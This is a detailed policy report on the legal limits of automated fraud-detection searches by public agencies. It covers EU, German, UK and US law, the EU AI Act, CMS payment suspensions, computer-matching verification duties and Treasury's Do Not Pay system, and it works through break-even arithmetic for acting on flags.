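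Under the judgment, a member of the unit's staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means". The unit may not pass a match to the police or other authorities if the review finds nothing that could justify a reasonable suspicion, or if the reviewer has reason to think the match is discriminatory. Those authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result, and may not make a decision that significantly affects someone based on that result alone.

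Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the units must keep records of both the automated search and the review. A reviewer who sees one false match after another and has no written standard could gradually start to approve every match or dismiss every match. An auditor can use the written criteria and the records to check whether either has happened.

The judgment interprets one directive about air travel, so it doesn't directly bind a benefits agency. However, the judges relied on the EU Charter's rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, which also apply when national authorities carry out EU law, including the GDPR. A lawyer for someone wrongly flagged in a benefit search would cite the judgment. The agency could reply that it searches only its own claimants, whereas the passenger system monitors nearly everyone who flies, and that a benefit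 check is less serious than a suspicion of terrorism.

### The German ruling on police data

On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on an earlier step in the process, when police may run such an analysis at all. The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to connect their separate databases and analyse them with software. Hesse was already using a platform built on technology from Palantir, a US data analysis company, while Hamburg was not yet using its power.

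Even if the police in both states already held the data lawfully, the court said, analyzing it automatically is a new interference with people's rights because it can produce knowledge about people that no single record contained. For example, a witness's statement, a traffic accident report and a phone number may each be harmless, but together they can link someone to a suspect they barely know.

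The seriousness of the interference depends on the data and the method. It increases as the software draws in more people and more sensitive records, reveals more about those people, makes more errors, becomes more likely to discriminate, or becomes harder to follow. The court therefore allows police to run a highly intrusive analysis only to protect particularly important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if specific facts point to a danger. To let police use software on weaker grounds, a legislature has to limit the data and the methods by law.

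The challenged provisions let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. They placed hardly any limits on the data or methods police could use. The court struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest, to give the state time to write a new one.

The ruling rules out the argument that a search needs no justification of its own if the agency already has the records. It also makes the legal grounds for a search depend partly on the search's error rate, which gives police a reason to measure that rate. It doesn't ban police data analysis, set a required level of accuracy for the software, or apply directly to benefit agencies.

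### How the EU AI Act sorts these searches

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies alongside the GDPR but regulates systems mainly by their purpose. It bans some uses and allows others only if a system's makers and users meet duties on testing, data, records and human oversight. Like OMB's memorandum, it does not cover software that follows only rules written by people.

#### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

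Since February 2, 2025, the EU has banned using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

A model that uses new claimants' age, household and address history to predict who will commit benefit fraud comes very close to the banned use, particularly if the agency passes the results to prosecutors. A model that flags claimants who declared less income than their employers reported starts from a fact that someone can check. The Act's preamble also accepts tools that use suspicious transactions to assess the likelihood of financial fraud by companies, and customs tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers have hidden drugs.

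Two difficulties remain. Most benefit searches look for all wrong claims, including honest mistakes that aren't crimes, so an agency can say its model doesn't predict offences. The word "solely" also leaves the same loophole as in the Treasury bureaus' rule, because an agency might add one weak fact to the profile.

#### The high-risk list

The Act lists high-risk uses, several of which involve searches of this kind. These are the main ones, with their most important exceptions.

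| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Profiling people while police detect or investigate crime | High-risk |
| Assessing a person's risk of offending, not solely from a profile | High-risk when police use it |
| Assessing the security or migration risk of someone who wants to enter the EU | High-risk |
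| Tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings | Outside the police category |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excepted from the entry on credit scoring |

Tax and customs authorities run some of the largest searches, and the preamble says that AI meant specifically for their administrative proceedings shouldn't count as a police system. A refund filter used only to decide which returns to check would probably not be high-risk, while police would have to meet the full set of duties to use a similar model to profile suspects. The exception depends on the task rather than the agency, so the Dutch childcare model would seem to fall under the entry on benefits even though the tax authority ran it.

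The exception for financial fraud is part of the entry on creditworthiness, so it helps a bank that looks for stolen cards. The entry on public benefits has no matching exception, so a benefits agency can't avoid the duties by calling its search "fraud detection."

The agency has a better argument if its model only chooses claims for checking. It could say that such a model neither assesses eligibility nor revokes anything. This is a fair reading of each word on its own, but the agency looks for wrong claims in order to reduce or reclaim benefits. It would also be relying on a court to ignore how broadly the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" in the SCHUFA case.

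#### Tools that only spot deviations

A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One exemption covers AI that detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from those patterns, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

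This description refers to deviations in decisions, not in the people the decisions are about, so it does not cover anomaly detection in general. Suppose one caseworker refuses 40 per cent of applications while colleagues with similar cases refuse 15 per cent. Software that points this out to a manager could qualify, but software that flags an applicant for unusual spending would not, because that deviation is in the applicant's behaviour.

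A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Nearly every model that scores individual claimants does this, so the exemptions are much less useful to fraud teams than they first appear.

#### Dates

The high-risk duties for these listed uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, begin on August 2, 2028. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2, 2030, to make older high-risk systems comply.

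An agency that runs a benefit model in October 2026 therefore isn't yet bound by the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act's ban on predicting crime from a profile already applies, as does Article 22 of the GDPR. So for now, the GDPR gives people flagged by such a model more protection than the AI Act does.

### Proposals to change Article 22

Article 22 could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it in a separate package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to face them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

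This would help banks and online sellers more than governments, because the exception for decisions authorised by law would stay much the same. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22, and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an undated legal reference page, lists the original article as still in force in the EU.

### What the UK now allows

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced that copy's Article 22. The new rules are in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* and took full effect on February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox (2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and adds that the change isn't retroactive.

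An organisation may now take a significant decision by software alone without first finding a specific exception. It must have safeguards that give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

The old restriction still applies mainly to sensitive data. If a significant decision relies even partly on information such as health or ethnicity, software may make it alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law provides for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. A fraud model that uses a claimant's reported illness would have to meet this test. Automated decisions also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground meant mainly for organisations other than public authorities.

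Suppose the agency in the example with 57,500 flags automatically stops every flagged benefit and uses no sensitive data. In the EU this is unlawful unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the UK's data protection rules it can be lawful if the agency informs people and reviews the cases of those who object. But 49,500 people with correct claims would first lose money and have to ask for it back, and some would never ask. UK benefit law and the ordinary duty to act fairly may still prevent this, but UK data protection law no longer does by default.

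The charity Public Law Project criticised the change in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, saying that, except where sensitive data was involved, it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. One argument for the change is that the old rule restricted automatic approvals as much as automatic refusals, because granting a benefit also has a legal effect. Agencies can now more easily pay straightforward claims within minutes, but Parliament could have allowed that without also relaxing the rule for refusals.

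#### Meaningful human involvement

A decision is solely automated under the Act "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" and only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling. If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement and which decisions count as significant. The government runs many of the searches this report covers, so it has an interest in defining meaningful involvement broadly.

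Most of the detail comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on March 31, 2026, and took comments until May 29 (ICO, 2026). The ICO says it will withdraw the previous guidance when it finalises the new version, so organisations should treat the draft as a sign of the regulator's thinking rather than settled law.

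According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a law firm's summary, the draft requires active involvement by someone who is "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. That person must act before the organisation applies the decision, and occasional spot checks aren't enough. Some common arrangements would fail this test:

- An agency suspends a benefit overnight and an employee checks the case the next morning. The involvement comes too late for the suspension, although a delay of a few hours might not be significant enough to count.
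- A supervisor checks 5 per cent of automatic refusals. The other 95 per cent have no human involvement at all.
- An untrained employee sees only a score and has 30 seconds to confirm it.

The draft also gives "decision" a broad meaning. *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the ICO proposes to include any "conclusion or outcome" of a certain kind, an approach similar to that of the SCHUFA judgment. UK courts may take account of that judgment but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK had left the EU.

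The regulator examined recruitment software that employers described as decision support and concluded that in many cases the tools were in practice making the decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The regulator's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither document concerns benefit fraud, but both suggest that an auditor should watch what staff do before accepting the label "decision support".

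When DWP uses its model for Universal Credit advances, the final decision probably would not count as solely automated, because staff make it without knowing who had a high score. Software alone chooses whom to check, though. For advances, the short delay caused by a check is unlikely to affect most people significantly, but selection for a Targeted Case Review is much more likely to do so.

A firmer standard may follow. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) notes that regulations in force since May 12, 2026, require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The firm expected the code later that year.

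#### Weaker rules for police and intelligence agencies

UK police have similar rules, but only for decisions with an *adverse* effect. They can skip the four safeguards when this is necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, to protect public or national security, or for a few other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Police may therefore act on a flag before anyone has reviewed it and without telling the person, as long as an officer reviews it properly soon afterwards. For air passengers, the Court of Justice required the review to come first.

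The test is weaker still for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an analyst could have rejected the flag, even if the analyst never opened the file.

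## Choose what a flag may set off

The law usually leaves an agency some choice about what to do after a flag. The agency can put the claim on a list for an employee to read, or it can stop the claimant's payments that night. It should decide before launch which steps a flag may trigger on its own. Otherwise busy staff will decide case by case, while looking at a high score.

### The steps in order of harm

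| Step | Harm if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed first | Can the agency undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in a review queue | Some loss of privacy | The flag | Yes, by closing the file |
| Request for documents | Hours of work, and worry | The flag, after a look at records the agency already holds | No, but the loss is usually small |
| Identity check | A few minutes, or a lost application for someone without the right papers | The flag | Usually, if the person can try another way |
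| Interim hold with a short deadline | Late money | A flag precise enough to pass a break-even test | Partly: it can pay the money but can't reverse an eviction |
| Suspension until an investigation ends | Months without income | Evidence besides the flag | Partly, and less as time passes |
| Termination | Loss of the income | Confirmed facts, and the person's answer to them | Partly, through an appeal and back pay |
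| Penalty | A debt and a record of dishonesty | Confirmed facts, including intent if the penalty is for fraud | The money yes, the reputation hardly |

The evidence column is a suggested minimum and doesn't restate any one country's law. The order can also change with the details. For example, a document request with a short deadline can end the benefit of someone who was ill or away.

### A break-even rule

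An agency can compare the good and the harm a step does with a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, B the loss that the step prevents if it is right, and C the harm that the step does if it is wrong. On average, the step prevents p × B and causes (1 − p) × C. It is worth taking when the first amount is larger, which happens when:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a 30-day hold saves $1,000 on a wrong claim and costs someone with a correct claim $300 in late fees and borrowing. The hold is justified only if more than 300 / 1,300, or 23 per cent, of flags are right. In the million-claims example, only 13.9 per cent are. Holding payments on all 57,500 flagged claims would save $8 million but cost people with correct claims almost $15 million. A check that costs $20 is justified if just over 2 per cent of flags are right, so the same flags easily justify it.

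The agency doesn't have to treat every flag alike. Suppose 40 per cent of the 5,000 highest-scoring flags are right, compared with 11 per cent of the other 52,500. Only the first group passes the 23 per cent bar, so the agency could hold payments on those flags and just check the rest. It would need to measure precision separately for high scores to find out whether they pass.

Agencies can easily overstate B by counting everything a false claim would have cost over a year. If that were $12,000, using it would lower the bar to 2.4 per cent. The hold saves only what the agency would have paid out during the check and could not have recovered later, because the check would expose the false claim within weeks whether or not the agency held the payments.

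A more basic objection is that B and C are not in the same unit. Losing $300 hardly affects the treasury, but a family that can't pay its rent may lose its home. An agency can give harm to the family extra weight. No formula can set that weight, but publishing it would at least let outsiders challenge it. If each dollar the family loses counts three times, the bar for the hold rises from 23 to 47 per cent, and even the 5,000 highest-scoring flags fail to meet it. The bar for the $20 check rises only to about 6 per cent, so checking, unlike holding, remains justified under a wide range of views about fairness.

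### What the US Constitution requires before a benefit stops

US constitutional law offers a way to choose that doesn't depend on dollar figures. The government may not take someone's property without due process, and the Supreme Court has held that property includes a benefit the person already receives.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended their welfare payments. The city gave them seven days' notice and explained its questions about their eligibility in a letter and a meeting with a caseworker. But they could not appear before the official who made the final decision, present evidence to that official in person, or question the witnesses against them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to let them do these things before it stopped the payments. The hearing could be informal, but written statements weren't enough, particularly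 when the case depended on whether someone was telling the truth.

The government argued that it saved money by stopping payments as soon as it had reason to believe someone was ineligible. The Supreme Court held that this saving did not justify delaying the hearing until after payments stopped. A fraud flag is at most a reason to believe someone is ineligible, so the ruling applies equally to an agency that wants software to end welfare payments.

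In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe Eldridge a hearing before it stopped his disability benefits. He had received them since 1968, but a state agency reviewed his case and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He sued, relying on *Goldberg*, and two lower courts agreed that he was owed a hearing first.

The disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. The government argued that disability decisions rest mainly on medical evidence and rarely on whether the claimant is believable. Eldridge could still have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won.

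Even so, Eldridge had far more protection before his benefits stopped than a claimant whom software cuts off overnight. The agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him its reasons. Its procedures also let him read his file and submit more evidence. An agency can't cite the case to defend ending someone's benefits without warning because of a flag.

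The Court said that judges should generally weigh three factors to decide which procedures are due. For the benefit search in the example, they work out as follows:

- **The private interest.** A benefit for people on low incomes pays for food and rent, so this interest is strong. It is usually weaker for a tax refund, though some low earners rely on theirs.
- **The risk of a wrong decision, and the value of another safeguard.** If the agency ended every flagged benefit, 49,500 of the 57,500 terminations would be wrong. Comparing the claims with wage records and asking claimants to explain would prevent many of them.
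- **The government's interest, including cost.** Checking every flag at $20 would cost $1.15 million. Paying the 8,000 wrong claims for another month, at $1,000 each, would cost $8 million. The total is still well below the harm from holding every flagged payment for a month, and termination does more harm than a hold.

All three factors count against ending the benefit on the flag alone. A flag would normally be enough for a five-minute identity check because the private interest is so small. The Court has sometimes accepted a lighter procedure for cases between these extremes. For example, a state had to hold a hearing on whether a driver was probably at fault before taking away their licence, but it didn't have to settle who was liable.

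The factors resemble the terms of the break-even rule, but the Court did not say how much weight each one gets, so two officials could agree on the facts about a search and still disagree about whether a three-week hold is fair.

### Checks at the border and for student aid

At the US border, a flag has a fairly mild consequence. When a traveller matches a pattern in the screening system, officers treat the match as a sign that further inspection may be warranted. According to DHS, officers review the first match and any later ones to confirm that the person is still of interest. The system doesn't score travellers.

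For most people, a wrong match probably means a delay and some questions. But the harm can be greater, because officers also use the system when deciding whether to admit someone. It also screens visa applications and ranks people who may have overstayed a visa, and immigration agents open cases from that list. An auditor should therefore trace a match to the last decision it influences.

The Education Department's Office of Federal Student Aid runs fraud detection on applications as students submit them. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that flagged applicants can present additional credentials to prove their identity. Colleges tell the office whether the screening is creating barriers for eligible students, and the office can adjust the sensitivity in response.

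This is a good use of an uncertain flag, because a real student can resolve it without waiting for an investigation. It works less well for a student who has no passport or has lost touch with the parents who hold the documents. Complaints from colleges may not cover students who give up and never enrol, so the office would need to count the applicants who fail the check and don't return.

### Consequences that follow automatically

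Some systems, such as the IRS refund filter, impose the consequence automatically. The Treasury Department reports that the filter stops suspicious refunds "systemically", which indicates that no employee decides first. The filter can screen a return again, and clear it, when the taxpayer proves their identity or an employer's wage statement arrives. But some taxpayers must act before they get their money.

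Whether these holds pass the break-even test depends on the share of flags that are right, which for 2024 was between about 4 and 45 per cent. If 45 per cent of flags are right, holding a $3,000 refund is worthwhile as long as it does less than about $2,450 of harm to an honest taxpayer, and most short delays would pass easily. If only 4 per cent are right, the limit is $125, which a few weeks without the money could exceed for a family in debt. The IRS can't show that its holds are proportionate until it resolves more of the flagged cases.

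Border software also acts automatically on cargo. It scores each inbound shipment, and in some places it holds a shipment when the score passes a threshold. DHS allows these automatic holds but has officers review matches on travellers. That division is sensible because holding travellers takes away some of their liberty, while the harm from holding a container is a financial cost to its importer.

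### Payment suspensions in Medicare and Medicaid

Medicare is a US health insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Medicaid, which the states run with federal help, covers people on low incomes. Officials in both schemes can stop paying a doctor, clinic or supplier during an investigation if they find a "credible allegation of fraud". Patients keep their insurance, but they may lose their doctor if the clinic can't survive without the money.

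The Medicare rules are in *Suspension of Payment, Recovery of Overpayments, and Repayment of Scholarships and Loans*, part of eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An allegation can come from any source and is credible when it has "indicia of reliability", or signs that officials can trust it. The sources listed include "claims data mining" and tips to a fraud hotline. Further evidence must verify the hotline tips, but the rules set no such condition for data mining.

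Read literally, the rules let officials suspend payments because of a pattern in the claims, with no other evidence. But the pattern must show signs of reliability, and an unusual bill flagged by a model that is usually wrong shows few. The model's measured precision would be a natural test, although the rules don't require it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, must also consult the health department's inspector general before it suspends payments on this ground.

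The Medicaid rules in eCFR's *Program Integrity* require more checking. They describe a credible allegation as one the state has verified, and they require the state to review the evidence carefully, case by case. A state that identifies a questionable practice must first conduct a preliminary investigation, so a flag is not enough by itself.

| | Medicare | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CMS, after consulting the inspector general | The state Medicaid agency |
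| Must they suspend? | No, they may | Yes, unless there is good cause not to |
| Notice | CMS decides whether to give it beforehand | Within 5 days afterwards; police or prosecutors can have it delayed up to 90 days |
| Provider's reply | A written rebuttal | Written evidence, and an administrative review if state law requires one |
| Repeated checks | Every 180 days | Investigators confirm every quarter that the case is still open |
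| End | When the investigation ends, or after 18 months with exceptions | When investigators find too little evidence or legal proceedings finish |

Once a Medicaid allegation is credible, the state has a strong incentive to suspend payments. Except for emergency care, the federal government won't contribute to payments that the state should have suspended, according to a CMS bulletin (2011). A cautious state can still find good cause not to suspend. The most common example is a request from investigators who don't want to alert the suspect, according to JD Supra, a legal commentary site.

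Some of the exceptions protect patients. A state may keep paying the only doctor in a community, or suspend payments only for the type of claim under suspicion. CMS can continue to pay if a suspension would endanger patients' lives or health. In the break-even rule for a clinic, C should include the harm to its patients, who may lose care even though nobody suspects them.

The time limits are harder to defend, because an allegation of fraud can hold up a provider's money for longer than reliable evidence of an overpayment. If CMS has reliable information that it has overpaid a provider but doesn't suspect fraud, it can normally suspend payments for 180 days and extend the suspension once, for a total of about a year. That limit doesn't apply when fraud is alleged. CMS must then generally release the money after 18 months, but it can continue the suspension if the inspector general is considering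 a penalty or the Justice Department asks for more time.

The provider can answer the allegation, and the regulation on FindLaw gives officials 15 days to consider the reply. But Healio (2013), a medical news site, noted that a provider whose reply fails to persuade them can't appeal the suspension and has to wait for the investigation to finish. A hospital chain may be able to wait, but a small clinic that depends on Medicare could close before anyone decides whether it did anything wrong.

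### How CMS gets from an alert to a suspension

CMS has too many claims for people to read. Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of its Center for Program Integrity, said at an event that her office of about 500 people is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day and runs about 250 models daily to find where the risk is greatest (FedScoop, *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*). MeriTalk later reported more than 300 models.

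The models alert staff to providers whose billing is outside the expected range. Investigators compare each alert with other data to decide whether to go further. Bethany Messick, a deputy director at the center, said that experts make the decision before the agency acts, and that AI tools help staff look for false positives.

The highest-risk cases go to a group that CMS calls the Fraud War Room. Lawyers, investigators and staff from the inspector general's office meet for three hours twice a week and decide which payments to stop. According to *Crushing Fraud*, CMS's annual report for 2025, the group began work in March and suspended more than $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers that year. If it met every week, it had about 260 hours of meetings, or roughly an hour for each provider it suspended. That is far more time than a single employee spends when approving each flag in 30 seconds,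 though the average would be lower if the group also discussed many providers it did not suspend.

CMS later barred 127 of the 249 suspended providers, or 51 per cent, from billing Medicare. This is only a rough guide to how often the suspensions were right, because some of the other 122 may still have been under investigation, and CMS can bar a provider without a court finding fraud. If about half were right, suspending providers was worthwhile as long as the harm to an honest provider and its patients was no greater than the losses prevented by suspending a dishonest one.

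CMS investigated 7,701 providers for potential fraud in 2025 and imposed 537 suspensions, about one for every 14 investigations. Its "automated edits", which are programmed checks that reject claims before payment, don't get the same scrutiny. An edit that rejects a bill for a patient who died last year needs little judgement, but one that rejects a bill because it resembles past fraud takes adverse action based on a prediction. An auditor should ask CMS which kind each edit is.

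Iwugo also said that CMS usually dropped an action before 2025 if it carried any legal risk, but now weighs that risk against the possible gain. This is also a break-even calculation, but as she described it, the downside is the risk to CMS. A provider that can't afford to sue creates little legal risk, even if a wrong suspension would hurt it badly.

### What CMS counts as savings

The results look impressive. CMS (2026) claims $41.9 billion in Medicare savings for fiscal year 2025, up from $26.3 billion the year before, and a return of $22.30 for every dollar it spent on this work. The total has three parts:

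| Type of saving | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost avoidance, such as barring providers and automatically denying claims | $28.4 billion | 68% |
| Payment accuracy | $7.3 billion | 17% |
| Recoveries | $6.3 billion | 15% |

Only the recoveries are money that CMS got back. Cost avoidance is an estimate of what it would otherwise have paid, and for a barred provider CMS has to guess what the future bills would have been. The fact sheet doesn't mention any deduction for legitimate claims that CMS denied by mistake, and if CMS makes none, a wrongful denial raises the reported savings. It also doesn't separate what the models contributed from what staff would have found anyway.

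The program may well be worthwhile even if only recoveries are counted. The stated return implies spending of about $1.9 billion, so recoveries alone would bring in more than $3 for each dollar spent. But a search can be profitable for the government and still treat some providers unfairly.

The amount of fraud left to find is also uncertain. Iwugo said it is $100 billion. Officials often support such claims with figures for improper payments, but CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) warns that these figures don't measure fraud. Improper payments include underpayments and payments for which someone didn't supply enough information.

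### How far the need for speed goes

The best argument for acting on a flag at once is that money is hard to get back. Under its old approach, which it calls "pay and chase", CMS paid claims first and investigated later, and by then some providers had spent the money or disappeared. Part-way through fiscal year 2026, CMS had identified $1.8 billion in Medicare overpayments and collected $378 million, about a fifth, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Trump admin blocks over $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare lab payments*. CMS may collect more later, and some of the $378 million may relate to earlier years. Speed also matters because organised groups can submit false claims to several programs faster than staff can read them.

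These are good reasons to stop a doubtful payment before it goes out, but they don't justify a termination. While a hold lasts, it protects the money as well as a termination does, and the agency can still pay if the flag turns out to be wrong. The agency can therefore respond to fast-moving fraud without deciding guilt on the first day.

The argument also supports a deadline for holds, because the harm of a hold grows while the payment it protects stays the same. Suppose a hold on a $1,000 payment costs an honest claimant $10 a day. If 13.9 per cent of flags are right, the expected harm exceeds the expected saving after about 16 days. For the 5,000 highest-scoring flags, 40 per cent of which are right, this takes about 66 days. Real harm doesn't grow so evenly, since even one day's delay can do serious harm if the rent is due.

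Staff also have to be able to meet the deadline. If they can check 500 flags a day, they need 115 days for all 57,500 but only 10 for the top 5,000. The agency should hold only as many payments as it can check in time. When the deadline passes, it should release the money unless someone has found evidence against the claim, because staff have little reason to hurry if holds continue by default.

Speed matters most for a single payment to someone the agency may never deal with again, such as a tax refund or the first large bill from a new supplier. It matters less for a claimant who will still receive benefits next year, because the agency can often deduct an overpayment from later payments. If it could recover $600 of the $1,000 this way, a hold would protect only $400, and the chance of overpayment needed to justify a hold that does $300 of harm would rise from 23 to 43 per cent.

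In the US, even a short hold on payments to a family already living on welfare may be unlawful. The Court in *Goldberg* was concerned with people losing the money they lived on before they had a hearing, and a hold can do this just as a termination can. An agency that suspects such a family would be safer to keep paying while it quickly checks the facts, and to accept that it will not recover some of the money.

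## Verify the flag before acting against anyone

An agency that opens a file because of a flag still has to check whether the flag is right. US law is unusually exact about what this involves. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974 (5 U.S.C. § 552a), governs searches in which software compares one set of records with another, such as lists of benefit claimants and wages.

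### What the 1988 Act requires

Under subsection (p), an agency must verify information from a match, notify the person and give them time to respond before it uses that information to suspend, terminate, reduce or finally deny their federal benefit, or to take "other adverse action".

The word "suspend" covers interim holds, so the Act does not allow an agency to stop a monthly benefit while it is still checking a match. New applicants have less protection, because the Act mentions only a *final* denial, and an agency could argue that a slow decision isn't one.

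Verification has to be independent, which the Act defines as investigating and confirming the specific information that the agency is using against the person. Where income or assets are involved, staff must confirm:

- the amount
- whether the person actually had access to it for their own use
- the period or periods when they had it.

Suppose a benefit has a savings limit of $2,000, and a match finds $12,000 in an account under a claimant's name. The bank confirms the balance. But the account belongs to the claimant's mother, who added her daughter's name so that someone could pay the bills if she fell ill. The daughter has never used the money for herself. In another case, the money might be the claimant's own, but from an inheritance that arrived after the benefit ended. The match is accurate in both cases, and neither claimant has broken the rule.

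After verifying the information, the agency must send the person a notice of its findings and of their right to contest them. It must then wait for the response period set by the benefit programme's rules, or 30 days if they don't set one. An agency may act sooner only if it determines that waiting could harm or seriously threaten public health or safety. There is no exception for money lost during the wait, so Congress accepted that agencies would sometimes make another payment to someone who wasn't entitled to it.

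Each agency that takes part in matching must have a Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials and the agency's inspector general, if it has one. The board can waive independent verification only if the information is limited to who received a benefit and how much another agency paid them, and there is high confidence that it is accurate. For example, a board might accept the Social Security Administration's own record that it pays someone $900 a month. It could not accept a fraud score, because a score is a prediction about a person, not a record of a payment. The notice and waiting period still apply after a waiver.

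The agencies that supply the records also have to enforce these rules. If a supplier has reason to believe the recipient is acting on unverified matches, it must stop sending the data.

### Searches outside the Act

Many of the searches described so far fall outside the Act:

- **Searches of an agency's own records.** The Act exempts these unless the agency wants to act against federal personnel.
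- **Tax administration.** This exemption covers the IRS refund filter.
- **Fraud searches by the health department.** Congress exempted these in 2010, so the Medicare agency's matching for fraud is outside too.
- **Criminal investigations of a named person.** The exemption applies to law enforcement agencies that have already opened the investigation.
- **Foreign counterintelligence.**

The Act also defines an "individual" as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so companies and people on temporary visas can't rely on it.

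These limits depend mostly on where the data came from and who is searching. If the agency with 1,000,000 claims and 57,500 flags runs its model only on its own claim records, the Act doesn't apply. If engineers add wage data from another agency to check eligibility, the search probably becomes a matching programme, and staff must then verify each flag before they cut a benefit. The added data may well make the flags more accurate, so claimants can have less protection when the evidence against them is weaker.

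An agency that the Act doesn't cover can still adopt its checks, and constitutional due process applies to many of these cases anyway. Officials can support both more data sharing and verification. At a House hearing in January 2026, Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, suggested that Congress might change the Privacy Act to let agencies share data for fraud investigations. FedScoop's *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say* (2026) reports that he also called AI output "indicators of fraud" and said it was critically important that an expert investigator examine them.

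### Do Not Pay

The Treasury's Do Not Pay system is the largest test of whether agencies can match far more data and still verify the results. Agencies use it to check the people and companies they are about to pay against lists of dead people, debtors, prisoners and barred contractors.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to use the system more and told the Treasury to remove administrative barriers. Vought's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) set the terms for a four-year waiver of one part of the 1988 Act. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) put the waiver into effect from September 10, 2025, to September 10, 2029.

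The waiver removes the need for a formal matching agreement under subsection (o). It does not change subsection (p), and Vought reminds agencies that they must still verify matches independently and give people notice. He also requires a simpler data-sharing agreement with verification procedures. Agencies still have to report new matching programmes to Congress and wait for public comment.

| | Matching agreement under the 1988 Act | Minimum data-sharing agreement under the waiver |
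|---|---|---|
| Procedures for verifying matches | Required | Required |
| Data security and limits on passing data on | Required | Required |
| Information on how accurate the records are | Required | Not listed |
| Justification and estimated savings | Required | Not listed |
| Expiry | 18 months at most, with a possible one-year renewal | None listed, though the waiver itself ends after four years |

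Staff therefore have the same duty to check each match, but an agency can start matching without writing down what is known about the records' accuracy. That information would help the agency decide how many investigators it needs. The old agreements also gave the Data Integrity Board a regular chance to stop a programme that was working badly.

The system has grown quickly. Cohen (2026) reports in *Treasury says it screened 1.1 billion federal payments worth $3.7 trillion* that, according to the Treasury's figures for fiscal 2026, access rose from about 4 per cent of federal programmes to about 99 per cent within a year. Some newer tools go beyond simple matching. A Treasury official said in January that machine learning was already in use, according to FedScoop's *Treasury eyes expanded data access for agencies in fight against fraud*.

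#### What a match proves

A match in the Do Not Pay portal doesn't establish that a payment is wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) reports that most of the Defense Department's matches were false. In one kind of error, the portal matched a living vendor's taxpayer number to a dead person's Social Security number. Nearly all the payments in the remaining matches were proper under contract rules, and the department has historically judged every flagged payment to be proper.

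Staff have to check both whether the record is about this person and whether it affects this payment, because even a true match may not make the payment improper. A company on the list of barred contractors can often go on receiving money under a contract it already had, and an individual on the list can still draw a Social Security pension. GAO's *Federal Data* (2026) found 2,074 awards to recipients who were on the list at the time. GAO cautioned that these matches alone did not show that any award was improper, so someone would have to examine each one.

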